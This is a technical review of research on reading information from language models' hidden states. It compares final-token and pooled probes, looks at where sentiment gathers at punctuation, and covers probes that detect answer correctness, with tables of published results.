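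In a five-token text with three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last, three from the fourth and only one from the fifth token to itself. Early tokens therefore have more chances to influence the final state, but a token has little influence if all its routes have small weights. Barbero and colleagues call this over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks. Their derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the input. It gives only an upper bound, so it can prove that a token's influence is small but not that it is large.

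In an extreme case, two different texts can have almost the same final state. Barbero and colleagues proved that if information about position fades with distance, repeating a sequence's last token once more changes the final state less and less as the sequence gets longer. In Gemma 7B, they compared strings of ones that differed in length by one digit. At around 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of numerical precision. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states distinguishable. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns identical states, so it doesn't rule out nearly identical ones. Film reviews are rarely this repetitive, so Barbero and colleagues' result doesn't show how often the final state loses a review's sentiment.

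Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, extended the analysis to mean pooling. Let A(j, i) be the overall influence of token i on token j across all layers, scaled so that the influences on each token j add up to 1. For some constant K that depends on the number of layers, a small change to token i moves the two readouts by at most:

final token: K · A(n, i)

mean: (K/n) · [A(1, i) + A(2, i) + … + A(n, i)]

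Ding and colleagues conclude that mean pooling is more robust, because a word can influence the average through any token, not just the last. But the bounds for all the input tokens sum to K under both methods, so mean pooling redistributes sensitivity among the words without increasing the total. With four tokens, one layer and even attention, the final-token bound is 0.25K for every word, while the mean's bounds are 0.52K, 0.27K, 0.15K and 0.06K, which favour the start of the text. Mean pooling helps more clearly when the final token attends mostly to something uninformative, such as the opening marker, because each word still influences the mean through its own state.

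Their experiment on length gives more direct evidence. They made longer inputs by joining sentences and tested how well the vectors matched human ratings of similarity. The final token's performance fell sharply as the inputs grew, while the mean's was much more stable.

### What does the final state hold about coming tokens?

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how well the next few tokens can be predicted from a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B. They copied the state into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue from there. With a prompt trained for this purpose, the method matched the model's own prediction for the token two places ahead about 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used counts of token pairs. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably easier to predict than average.

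Accuracy in predicting the token two places ahead peaked at layer 14 of 28, while the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Linear maps mostly scored between 20% and 30% at layer 14, so that layer held much of the information in a form that a linear probe could not use.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) describes two ways a token's hidden state could come to contain information useful for later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes features that don't help with the next token and stores them for later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help predict the next token happen to be useful for later ones too. The experiments found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for Gemma 2. The features most associated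 with pre-caching contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that directly helped predict the next token.

How far ahead a model's current state carries information about its later states depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens on text generated from a formal grammar, but stayed fairly high when the model had to find a path through a graph.

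If the breadcrumbs hypothesis is broadly right, the final token's state encodes a label mainly to the extent that the label affects the next few tokens. Sentiment often does, because the next sentence of a favourable review will probably be favourable too. A label that has little effect on the next words, such as whether a review mentions the director, could be nearly absent from the final state even if it is easy to read from the words themselves.

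### Arrival and computation in a layer profile

The accuracy of a final-token probe at each layer depends both on when the model computes a feature and on when attention copies it to the last position. Suppose the model encodes "great" as praise by layer 3, at the word itself, and a head in layer 12 copies this to the final full stop. Probes on "great" and on the mean over all tokens would succeed from layer 3 onwards. A probe on the full stop would stay at chance through layer 11 and jump at layer 12, although the model computed nothing new about sentiment there.

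Attention might instead bring "not" and "good" to the final token separately, and a later feed-forward step might combine them into a negative judgement. The jump would then mark the computation. We can't tell from the curve alone which order occurred.

The previous token's embedding already contains its identity at layer 0, so a probe for that identity at the next position can improve only when attention copies the information across. Kim traced this copying to individual heads. Removing the three heads in the state tower that attended most to the previous token raised the loss by 0.095 to 0.202 nats on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text. Removing heads that rarely attended to the previous token raised it by only 0.007 to 0.020 nats. Kim also used activation patching, corrupting an earlier passage and then restoring the output of one of the previous-token heads.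 In six of the eight two-tower models tested, this reversed between 23% and 50% of the corruption's effect.

If sentiment information reaches the final token only in the middle layers, that would explain why sentiment in the larger Llama models was easiest to read from that token at layers 11 to 14, even though pooled probes did about as well by layer 3 or 4. Testing this would require probing every token at every layer to find where sentiment first becomes readable, then stopping the final token from attending to earlier words over a range of layers. If doing this at layers 10 to 14 ruined the final-token probe but didn't affect the probes on the earlier words, the mid-layer peak would reflect when the information reaches the final token.

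### What difference does the last token make?

The final state partly reflects the last token itself. If one review ends in "popcorn" and another in "refund", their final states differ for reasons that may have little to do with the label.

In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) tested how fragile the final-token readout is. They gave Mistral-7B a sentence and two candidates that began similarly, only one of which also matched the sentence's second half. They then checked which candidate's vector was closer to the sentence's. The final token's vector did well, but it did badly when they added one random token to the end of every sentence. They compared the vectors directly, so a trained probe might cope better.

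Ending every text with a full stop removes this source of variation. It doesn't seem to lose much information about the coming text. In GPT-J, Pal and colleagues correctly predicted the token two places ahead 47.8% of the time from punctuation and 51.9% of the time from lower-case words that follow a space. The test set had only about 157 punctuation marks, so the punctuation figure alone has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

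Developers of embedding models often append a special end marker instead. The marker is the same for every text, but during pretraining the text after it usually belongs to an unrelated document, which gives the model little training in gathering information about the earlier text there. *Pooling And Attention* (Tang and Yang, 2024) found that, in Mistral-7B without further training, the marker's best layer scored 0.08 higher than its last layer on sentence similarity and 0.04 higher on retrieval, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Llama 3 8B, the middle layers worked best.

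A chat template usually ends with tokens that open the assistant's turn. The model then has to predict the start of a reply, which makes information about the user's message more useful at that point. This may be why the template raised Zhang and Zhong's emotion score for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Giving every text the same last token might also have helped, but their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

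### Asking a question after the text

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, found a way to make the next-token prediction itself depend on a summary. Their method, PromptEOL, places each text in this template and reads the state of the last token:

This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

For "A jockey riding a horse.", the resulting state was most similar to the vocabulary entry for "Equestrian". When the prompt omitted "in one word", the state was most similar to an uninformative word such as "The", which could begin almost any longer explanation.

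The instruction has to come after the text to work this way. It can then change what the final token collects from the text's states, but not the states themselves, because they come before it.

Jiang and colleagues kept the language models frozen and trained logistic regressions on these states. On the SST film-review excerpts, the probe scored 93.1% with OPT 1.3B, 95.1% with LLaMA 7B and 96.0% with LLaMA 30B. Averaging BERT's token vectors gave 84.4%. Di Palma and colleagues' best final-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 95.3% on similar excerpts without such a suffix, so short reviews may not need one if researchers can choose which layer to probe.

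The benefit is clearer in Springer and colleagues' comparison of readouts from an untrained-for-embedding Mistral-7B, where the scores cover part of the MTEB benchmark:

| Input | Readout | Classification | Sentence similarity | Retrieval | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text once | Final token | 58.2 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 32.5 |
| Text once | Mean | 58.2 | 57.0 | 20.4 | 45.9 |
| Text and one-word question | Final token | 66.0 | 70.1 | 19.1 | 55.0 |
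| Text twice | Final token | 63.1 | 39.1 | 3.0 | 36.6 |
| Text twice | Mean of the second copy | 64.1 | 72.4 | 23.6 | 55.1 |

Classification is the most relevant of these tasks here because it is the only one that involves training a probe. The final token and the mean tied on it when the text appeared once, so the final token's very low scores on similarity and retrieval don't show that it lacked the information. In those comparisons, features that help predict the next token may have outweighed the meaning of the text.

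The suffix doesn't help every model equally. Ding and colleagues combined it with token prepending, a method that copies the final token's state to the start of the input between layers. Reading the final token after the one-word question did better than mean pooling on four of seven retrieval datasets with Gemma 2 9B, but worse on all seven with Mistral-7B. Springer and colleagues also found that the exact wording affected results much more for the one-word question than for repeating the text.

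Later methods vary the question, and *mEOL* (2026) extends the one-word approach to images and vector graphics. One template in *GenEOL* (2024) lists six emotions, contains an instruction to classify a Twitter message and ends with "means in one word". When the question is this specific, the final state largely contains the model's answer. A probe on that state shows what the model can infer when prompted, which may be more than it infers when it only reads the text.

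### Giving the model the text twice

Mean pooling also has a weakness, because the states of early tokens can't reflect anything that comes later. Springer and colleagues give the example of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The states for "She loves summer" are identical in both, which makes the averages too similar.

Their remedy, echo embeddings, is to put the text into the prompt twice and average only the second copy, where even the first word can attend to a complete version of the text. Ding and colleagues confirmed this mechanism by stopping the second copy from attending to the first, which lowered the average score on four sentence-similarity tasks from 68.0 to 54.3. Blocking other attention connections as a control left the score at 67.9.

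Repetition helped the final token much less, raising its average score only from 32.5 to 36.6. The final token already had access to the whole text, so it benefited mainly because the other tokens' states now reflected more of the text. The gain was larger for classification, at about 5 points. If a probe has to read the final token, repeating the text may be worth trying, but it roughly doubles the input length. In Ding and colleagues' retrieval tests, repetition made Mistral-7B take 3.45 times as long.

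Their own method avoids the second copy of the text. It divides the text into sentences and copies the hidden state of each sentence's last token to placeholder tokens nearer the start of the input, where the other tokens can attend to it in the next layer. With Mistral-7B, the method took 1.18 times as long as ordinary processing and beat echo embeddings on five of seven retrieval datasets. It still averages over tokens to produce the embedding.

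### Training a model to use the final token

Embedding models usually learn by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. If the vector is the final token's state, this training directly rewards the model for collecting the text's meaning there. In Springer and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, the final token scored 13.4 points below the mean of all token states before contrastive training and 1.0 point above it afterwards (63.98 against 62.96).

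Tang and Yang fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1.4 million examples with different pooling methods. They compared the end marker with an extra trained network that combines all the tokens' last-layer states:

| Task | End marker | Trained pooling network | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.830 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Classification | 0.724 | 0.721 | No |
| Retrieval | 0.539 | 0.550 | No |
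| Clustering | 0.450 | 0.443 | No |

In *LLM2Vec* (2024), averages over tokens beat the end marker in models with causal attention. In *NV-Embed* (2024), mean pooling had a higher average score than the end marker over 56 tasks. *NV-Embed* suggests that the end marker depends too much on the last few tokens. Some researchers left out mean pooling, however, because earlier work had found that it performed poorly with causal attention.

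More recent results are also mixed. *Text2Token* (2025) reports that its training method works better with the final token, while LLM2Vec works better with the mean. In *M3DR* (2025), which trains a Gemma 3 model to retrieve documents, the final token scored 49.3 and the mean 35.9. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested both with Llama-3.2-3B and found that each was ahead on one dataset, by only 0.011 and 0.015 in F1. A model can evidently learn to use either readout, and the choice matters less than whether the model was trained with it. None of these results shows that the final token of a frozen, general-purpose model is a good summary.

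### When is a final-token readout good enough?

For frozen models, the most direct comparison is by Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, who tested linear probes for 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and film-review sentiment. Most of the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. The scores below are averages over all 17 concepts, with chance at 0.5:

| Readout | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
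|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| One token at random | 0.766 | 0.772 | 0.757 |

Although the final token has access to the whole passage, it did no better on average than a token chosen at random. Many of these concepts, such as academic tone, affect the wording throughout a passage, so they can presumably be read from almost any token. Agarwal chose each model's layer based on the mean's score, which may have slightly disadvantaged the final token.

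The differences are larger on some concepts than on average. On six concepts of medium difficulty, including film-review sentiment, a method that averages each quarter of the passage and then averages the four results beat the final token by 0.042 to 0.113. The size of this lead is uncertain, because on long passages the method as defined is almost the same as the plain mean, yet it scored 0.010 higher than the mean overall. Either this gain came mostly from the two concepts with short texts, or the code differs from the definition.

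The best readout can differ between labels within a single study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance content in sentences. The final token worked best for environmental content, while max pooling worked best for social and governance content. The paper's explanation is that environmental content is the easiest to detect, so the final token may already carry enough information about it.

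A final-token probe is most likely to be adequate under these conditions:

- The next token depends on the label, because the input ends with a relevant question or with the start of a reply.
- Every text ends in the same token.
- The texts are short, or the label affects wording all the way through.
- The researcher chooses the layer using final-token scores, since the best layer for a pooled probe may come before the feature has arrived.
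- A trained probe reads the state, rather than a raw similarity score.

These conditions make a final-token probe more likely to succeed but don't guarantee it. The reliable check is to train a pooled probe on the same texts and count the texts that only one of the two probes classifies correctly. If the pooled probe doesn't get clearly more of those texts right than the final-token probe, the final token is good enough for that label and that kind of text.

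## Where along the text are sentiment and similar features held?

Small language models hold the sentiment of a review partly at its opinion words and partly at the commas, full stops and nouns that follow them. Experiments showed this by changing the hidden states of chosen tokens and measuring the effect on the output. It is unclear how far this extends to larger models, because the importance of punctuation differs a lot between the few models tested. By contrast, whether a model's answer is correct is usually easiest to read at the words that give the answer, which may come well before the end of the reply.

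### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They built prompts from a template:

I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it. Conclusion: This movie is

The adjective and verb were either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). From the hidden states of 55 adjectives, they estimated a sentiment direction d in five ways:

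- Mean difference subtracts the average state of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones.
- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and uses its weights.
- K-means sorts the states into two clusters without using the labels, then takes the line between the clusters' centres.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the states vary most, also without labels.
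- Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts d until swapping the states' components along d between positive and negative prompts has the largest effect on the model's next word.

The swap in DAS is a form of activation patching that changes only one direction. If h is a state from the current run, g is the matching state from a run with the opposite sentiment, and d has length 1, the patched state is

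h′ = h − (h·d)d + (g·d)d

For example, if d = (1, 0), h = (2, 5) and g = (−2, 1), then h′ = (−2, 5). The sentiment component comes from the other run, and the rest of the state stays the same.

The table compares the five directions. The first column of results gives their cosine similarity to the logistic regression direction in GPT-2 Small. For the second, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens from ordinary web text with the most extreme values along each direction and checked them against sentiment labels from GPT-4. The last column shows how often patching a single layer of Pythia 1.4B reversed the model's sentiment prediction on phrases from real film reviews.

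| Direction | Cosine with logistic regression | Agreement with GPT-4's labels | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 89% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 80% | 17.4% |
| PCA | 0.90 | 81% | 12.3% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 53.5% |
| K-means | 0.79 | 78% | 14.8% |
| Random | 0.005 | – | 0.6% |

The lowest similarity between any two methods was 0.73, for K-means and DAS. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so the agreement is far beyond chance. It is less surprising given that all the adjectives appeared in the same sentence, which left little besides sentiment for K-means and PCA to pick up. The agreement on web text is better evidence that the direction represents sentiment in general.

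DAS reversed about three times as many verdicts as any other method. It was the only method that used the model's output to choose the direction, and a direction that separates positive from negative words well may not be the one that affects the output most. DAS was less effective on the real reviews when it could use two or three dimensions (49.0% and 39.4%), which suggests the extra dimensions captured details of the template.

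### Why do middle layers transfer best?

When Tigges and colleagues fitted directions to the template and used them to patch real reviews, the best results came from layers near the middle of the model. They speculate that models form abstract concepts there.

A simpler test supports this. They fitted K-means to the adjectives and used the clusters to classify adverbs in sentences such as "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination". In GPT-2 Small, accuracy on adverbs was 50% at the embeddings, 84% at layer 6 and 32% at the final layer, 12. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was 47–50% from layer 0 to layer 5, 95% at layer 11 and 50% at the final layer, 24. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 38 adverbs, so the exact peaks are unreliable, but the rise in the middle layers is much too large to be noise.

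Part of the reason may be that a word's hidden state can't reflect its meaning in the sentence until information from the context reaches it. In "Don't doubt it", the state of "doubt" starts out with negative sentiment. Tigges and colleagues compared layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 Small on 27 such negations. The negated word's sentiment changed sign in 78% to 100% of them, depending on the method used to find the sentiment direction.

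The patching result could also arise because a change to an opinion word in a late layer has few layers left in which to reach the final token. Late patches would then have less effect even if the direction fits those layers equally well. The adverb test doesn't have this problem, because it involves no patching.

These results are compatible with the early plateau of Di Palma and colleagues' pooled probes on Llama. Those probes were trained on film reviews and could learn whatever form sentiment took at each layer, whereas the directions from the template had to work on a different kind of text. The middle layers may therefore represent sentiment in a more general form without making it easier to read for a probe trained on many similar reviews.

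### How sentiment reaches nouns and commas

When GPT-2 Small completes the template, the final token attends directly to the adjective and verb, but it also receives their sentiment through the second "movie", a word that expresses no opinion. Tigges and colleagues traced the behaviour to nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to "movie", and others copy it from there to the final token. Tigges and colleagues call this use of neutral tokens the "summarization motif". The two most important heads that write to "movie" had modest effects, of 7% and 4%, on the measure of the model's preference for positive over negative words.

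They found a stronger version in Pythia 2.8B, using very short stories about two people. In a typical story, the first sentence begins "John hates parties," and the second begins "Mary loves parties,". Both are then invited to a gala, and the model has to continue the text after "John feels very".

Tigges and colleagues measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's pre-softmax scores for "excited" and "nervous". Several heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and copied information from it to the second "John" and to "feels". Later heads copied that information to "very", the final token. Information about John's dislike of parties can therefore pass through two neutral positions before it affects the prediction.

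To measure how much the commas mattered, they replaced some tokens' attention values with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed, since the model could otherwise have attended less to the altered commas.

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and their commas | −75% |
| Phrases only | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

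Two commas thus had about as much effect as the phrases before them, although the phrases contained the words "loves" and "hates".

In a variant of the story, a full stop followed each preference and Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after it, about the colour of John's hat, for example. They then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases:

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Full-stop effect ÷ phrase effect |
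|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases, but this ratio doesn't show whether the full stops gained influence or the phrases lost it. The ratio also starts at 0.29, while the corresponding figure for the commas in the original stories is 0.97 (37/38). Even within one model and one task, the importance of punctuation depends heavily on the wording.

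### Removing sentiment from real reviews

Tigges and colleagues also tested natural text, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the film-review sentences from which SST-2 is drawn. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and compared Pythia 2.8B's scores for "positive" and "negative". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they removed the DAS sentiment direction from the hidden states.

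| Ablation | Change in logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, at every token | −71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Whole comma state replaced by the average comma | −17% | 81% |
| Random directions, at every token | Less than 1% | Over 99% |

The paper's abstract gives larger percentages for the same results because they are shares of above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction everywhere eliminates 76% of that accuracy, and removing it at commas eliminates 36%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so accuracy could fall by 50 points before reaching chance. It fell by 38 points in the first case (38/50 = 76%) and 18 in the second (18/50 = 36%). The description of the comma effect as "nearly half" of the total comes from 18/38, which is 47%.

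The commas' share is only 18/71, or about a quarter, when measured by logit difference, which includes changes too small to alter a review's verdict and so too small to affect accuracy. Neither share is exact, because other tokens can still supply sentiment after it is removed from the commas. Commas seem to account for between a quarter and a half of the direction's effect in these reviews.

Because the experiment started from correct answers, any disturbance could only lower accuracy. Removing random directions controls for this, and it did almost no harm. Replacing the entire comma state lowered accuracy about as much as removing the one direction, so most of what the model needed from the commas for this task apparently lay along that direction.

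The selection still limits the result to reviews the model can already classify, so we learn little about the ones it gets wrong. The experiment also lacks a comparison with other neutral words. If removing the direction from an equal number of words like "the" had the same effect, commas would just be one example of sentiment spreading to the tokens after an opinion.

All the models were small by current standards. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that DAS can overfit, and that their direction might combine several more specific sentiment features.

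Sentiment may well gather at a review's closing full stop too, which might be one reason final-token probes do well on short film reviews. In a longer review, commas and full stops in the middle may hold the sentiment of their own clauses, and a pooled probe would read those as well. None of these studies tested this by training probes on individual punctuation marks.

### Punctuation in other models

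In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found large differences between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the hidden states of some tokens to zero in one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if zeroing the full stops and question mark ruined accuracy, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything else.

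In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, this held only at the first of 24 layers. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient at layers 12, 15 and 17, but no layer met both conditions.

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence that information gathers at punctuation than it seems. In the model's last five layers, the question mark was sufficient without the full stops. But the question mark is also the last token in the example prompts, so it may matter in those layers only because the model prepares its answer at the final token. In layers 0 to 4, the full stops were necessary but not sufficient.

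Zeroing also gives later layers states unlike any they normally receive. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, but it fell as Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other words while keeping the full stops at zero. Restoring words can't remove information, so the fall must come from how later layers handle the unusual mixture of zeroed and intact tokens. If an input begins with a special marker, the sufficiency test zeroes that too, which could disrupt attention sinks and make punctuation look insufficient in some models.

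In another experiment, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state of the first full stop with one from a different prompt instead of zeros. They then counted how often the model answered according to the other prompt. In GPT-2, the effect peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, it jumped from just above 20% to around 60% at layer 4 and then fell back to 20%. Swapping the words of the first sentence had a large effect in the early layers and a much smaller one by layer 4. One would expect this pattern if information moves from the words to the full stop over the first few layers and then moves on. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect at any layer.

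These models answered logic questions after fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to sentiment in a frozen model. Still, the results give reason to doubt that every model gathers information at punctuation as Pythia does. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the differences might come from how much text a model can process or from Gemma's training on another model's outputs, but three models are too few to test either idea.

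In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states, combined across all layers. In OPT, Phi and Llama models of several sizes, punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. Punctuation and determiners carry little meaning themselves, which may leave more room for context in their hidden states.

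This fits the comma results and makes the missing comparison with "the" more important. The poor results for nouns don't contradict the role of "movie" in GPT-2, since an average over all nouns is weak evidence about one that is repeated in the prompt just before the model has to give a verdict.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from prompts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test with facts hidden in long texts. These drops are weak evidence that punctuation stores context, because deleting commas and full stops also removes clues about where clauses end and produces text unlike most of the training data.

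### The truth of a statement

Researchers often use a model's representation of the closing full stop to read whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises this practice. In "Boston is in the US.", the claim becomes true or false at "US", and the model may not carry that information forward to the full stop. The paper argues that a probe should be able to find the informative tokens itself.

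Which token ends the prompt may matter little if the prompt asks for a verdict. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) placed statements in a prompt that asked whether they were correct and ended with a cue for the answer. Changing the last token from a colon to a full stop left the truth direction nearly the same, especially in later layers. Removing the answer cue changed the direction more, making it resemble the one from statements with no question.

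### Correctness at the answer tokens

When a model writes a longer reply, the answer may come many tokens before the end. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested at which tokens in the reply a linear probe best predicts whether the answer is correct. They used free-form replies from four Mistral and Llama models on ten datasets. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the exact answer tokens are those of "Hartford", because changing them would change whether the reply is correct.

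The table shows how well the probes ranked correct replies above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. Orgad and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the best layer for each position.

| Model | Dataset | End of question | End of reply | Last answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Winobias (pronouns) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
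| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | IMDB (sentiment) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Winobias (pronouns) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | IMDB (sentiment) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The IMDB rows do not measure sentiment itself. The label is whether the model classified the review correctly.

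In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the reply went on, peaked at the answer and rose a little again at the end. No answer exists yet at the end of the question, so a probe there can only estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, however, a probe on the original Mistral-7B scored higher at the end of the question (0.88) than at the answer (0.84).

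The way Orgad and colleagues located the answers could have helped the probes somewhat. On open-ended questions, they located correct answers by matching them to the reference answer, but used a language model to locate incorrect ones. If the answers marked by the two methods tended to end on different kinds of token, a probe could have detected which method was used instead of whether the answer was wrong. This is less of a worry for tasks with a fixed set of answers, where they used simple rules. Winobias is one of these tasks, and the advantage was large there too.

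*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reads the last token of the reply's first sentence, because models often give the answer there. This simple rule detected hallucinations better than reading the last token of the whole reply, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer or extracting the model's own.

Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of question often did poorly on another. On a new dataset, probes seldom beat a simple score based on the probabilities the model gave to its answer tokens. They transferred somewhat between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. The position of the signal is therefore more consistent across tasks than the direction that represents it.

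### Where does the signal at the answer come from?

An answer token's state can contain information from both the question and the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, separated these two sources in 12 models by stopping later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's prediction for some replies but not for others, whose predictions also remained stable when the model processed the answer without the question.

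Luo and colleagues sorted the replies by whether the verdict changed, so the sorting itself partly produces any gap between the groups in that experiment. The test with the question removed gives more independent support. The replies that depended on the question were also more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. For obscure subjects, the probe seems to rely more on the answer itself, perhaps because some answers look like guesses whatever the question was.

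Later work suggests that the signal is less concentrated than the peak implies. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) built a detector for Qwen3.5-9B that uses hidden states, token probabilities, attention and the sizes of each layer's contributions. They removed one part of the text at a time and retrained the detector. Removing the answer tokens reduced performance the most, but only by about 0.02 when the prompt included supporting passages and 0.01 when it didn't. Removing the question or the passages reduced it by at most 0.006.

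Liu and colleagues conclude that the detector draws almost entirely on the answer. But the small losses suggest that much of the information is available in more than one place, since the full detector scored 0.932 with passages and 0.839 without. The comparison doesn't fully separate the question from the answer, because some features of the question tokens measure how much the answer attends to them.

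Some of the signal is present before the model gives an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Among 412 logic-question replies that gave no answer in their first 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted whether the reply would end up correct with a score of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. The size of this improvement is uncertain because only 45 of the replies were wrong, and its 95% interval runs from 0.129 to 0.365. The probe also did not beat every method that used only the visible text, so part of what it detected may have been how hard the question was.

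## How can a readout combine many tokens and layers?

A probe can read every token at every layer if it also learns how much weight to give each one. Such probes outperform an ordinary probe on one well-chosen layer on emotion tasks, but not on film reviews. On long inputs, averaging hides the few tokens that matter, so taking the highest score over short stretches of text works far better. The benefit of combining layers is less certain, because few experiments compare against an equally well-trained probe on the best single layer.

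### Tokens, then layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro built a probe that combines the hidden states of every token at every layer in two stages. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, so it has 29 sets of hidden states, counting the embeddings. The token stage combines each set into one vector. The layer stage combines the 29 vectors into a single vector v, and a linear classifier predicts the label from v.

They tested three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same one in both stages. In the formulas below, x₁ to x_N are either the token vectors of one layer or the 29 layer vectors.

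Pooling has nothing to learn. It sets v to the maximum or the mean of the vectors.

The scoring gate gives each vector a score and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

s_i = tanh(w·x_i)

α_i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)]

v = α₁x₁ + … + α_N x_N

Here w is a learned list of 3,072 numbers. The gate needs one list for the tokens of each of the 29 sets and one for the layers, so it has 30 × 3,072 = 92,160 weights, plus those of the linear classifier.

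The attention probe compares every vector with every other, much as the language model does. Three learned maps, Q, K and V, shrink each vector from 3,072 numbers to 96, which the probe divides among several heads. Each head computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of dimensions per head. A fourth map restores the 3,072 numbers, and the probe takes the mean or maximum of the results. Four maps in each of 30 attention modules make 30 × 4 × 3,072 × 96, or about 35.4 million weights.

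The table shows accuracy for the sentiment and emotion datasets and F1 for the two safety datasets. ToxicChat contains 10,166 prompts from conversations with chatbots, each labelled toxic or not. WildGuardMix has about 89,000 examples covering many kinds of harm. The last column is the gate's gain over pooling divided by the attention probe's gain over pooling.

| Test | Pooling | Gate | Attention | Gate's share of the gain |
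|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.07 | 95.05 | 95.15 | 91% |
| SST-2 | 92.29 | 94.42 | 95.39 | 69% |
| Emotion | 69.18 | 84.58 | 87.68 | 83% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.84 | 85.98 | 88.55 | 55% |
| ToxicChat | 73.53 | 80.49 | 84.51 | 63% |
| ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix | 53.33 | 64.81 | 72.88 | 59% |
| ToxicChat, with GPT-OSS-20B as the frozen model | 77.36 | 79.23 | 86.17 | 21% |

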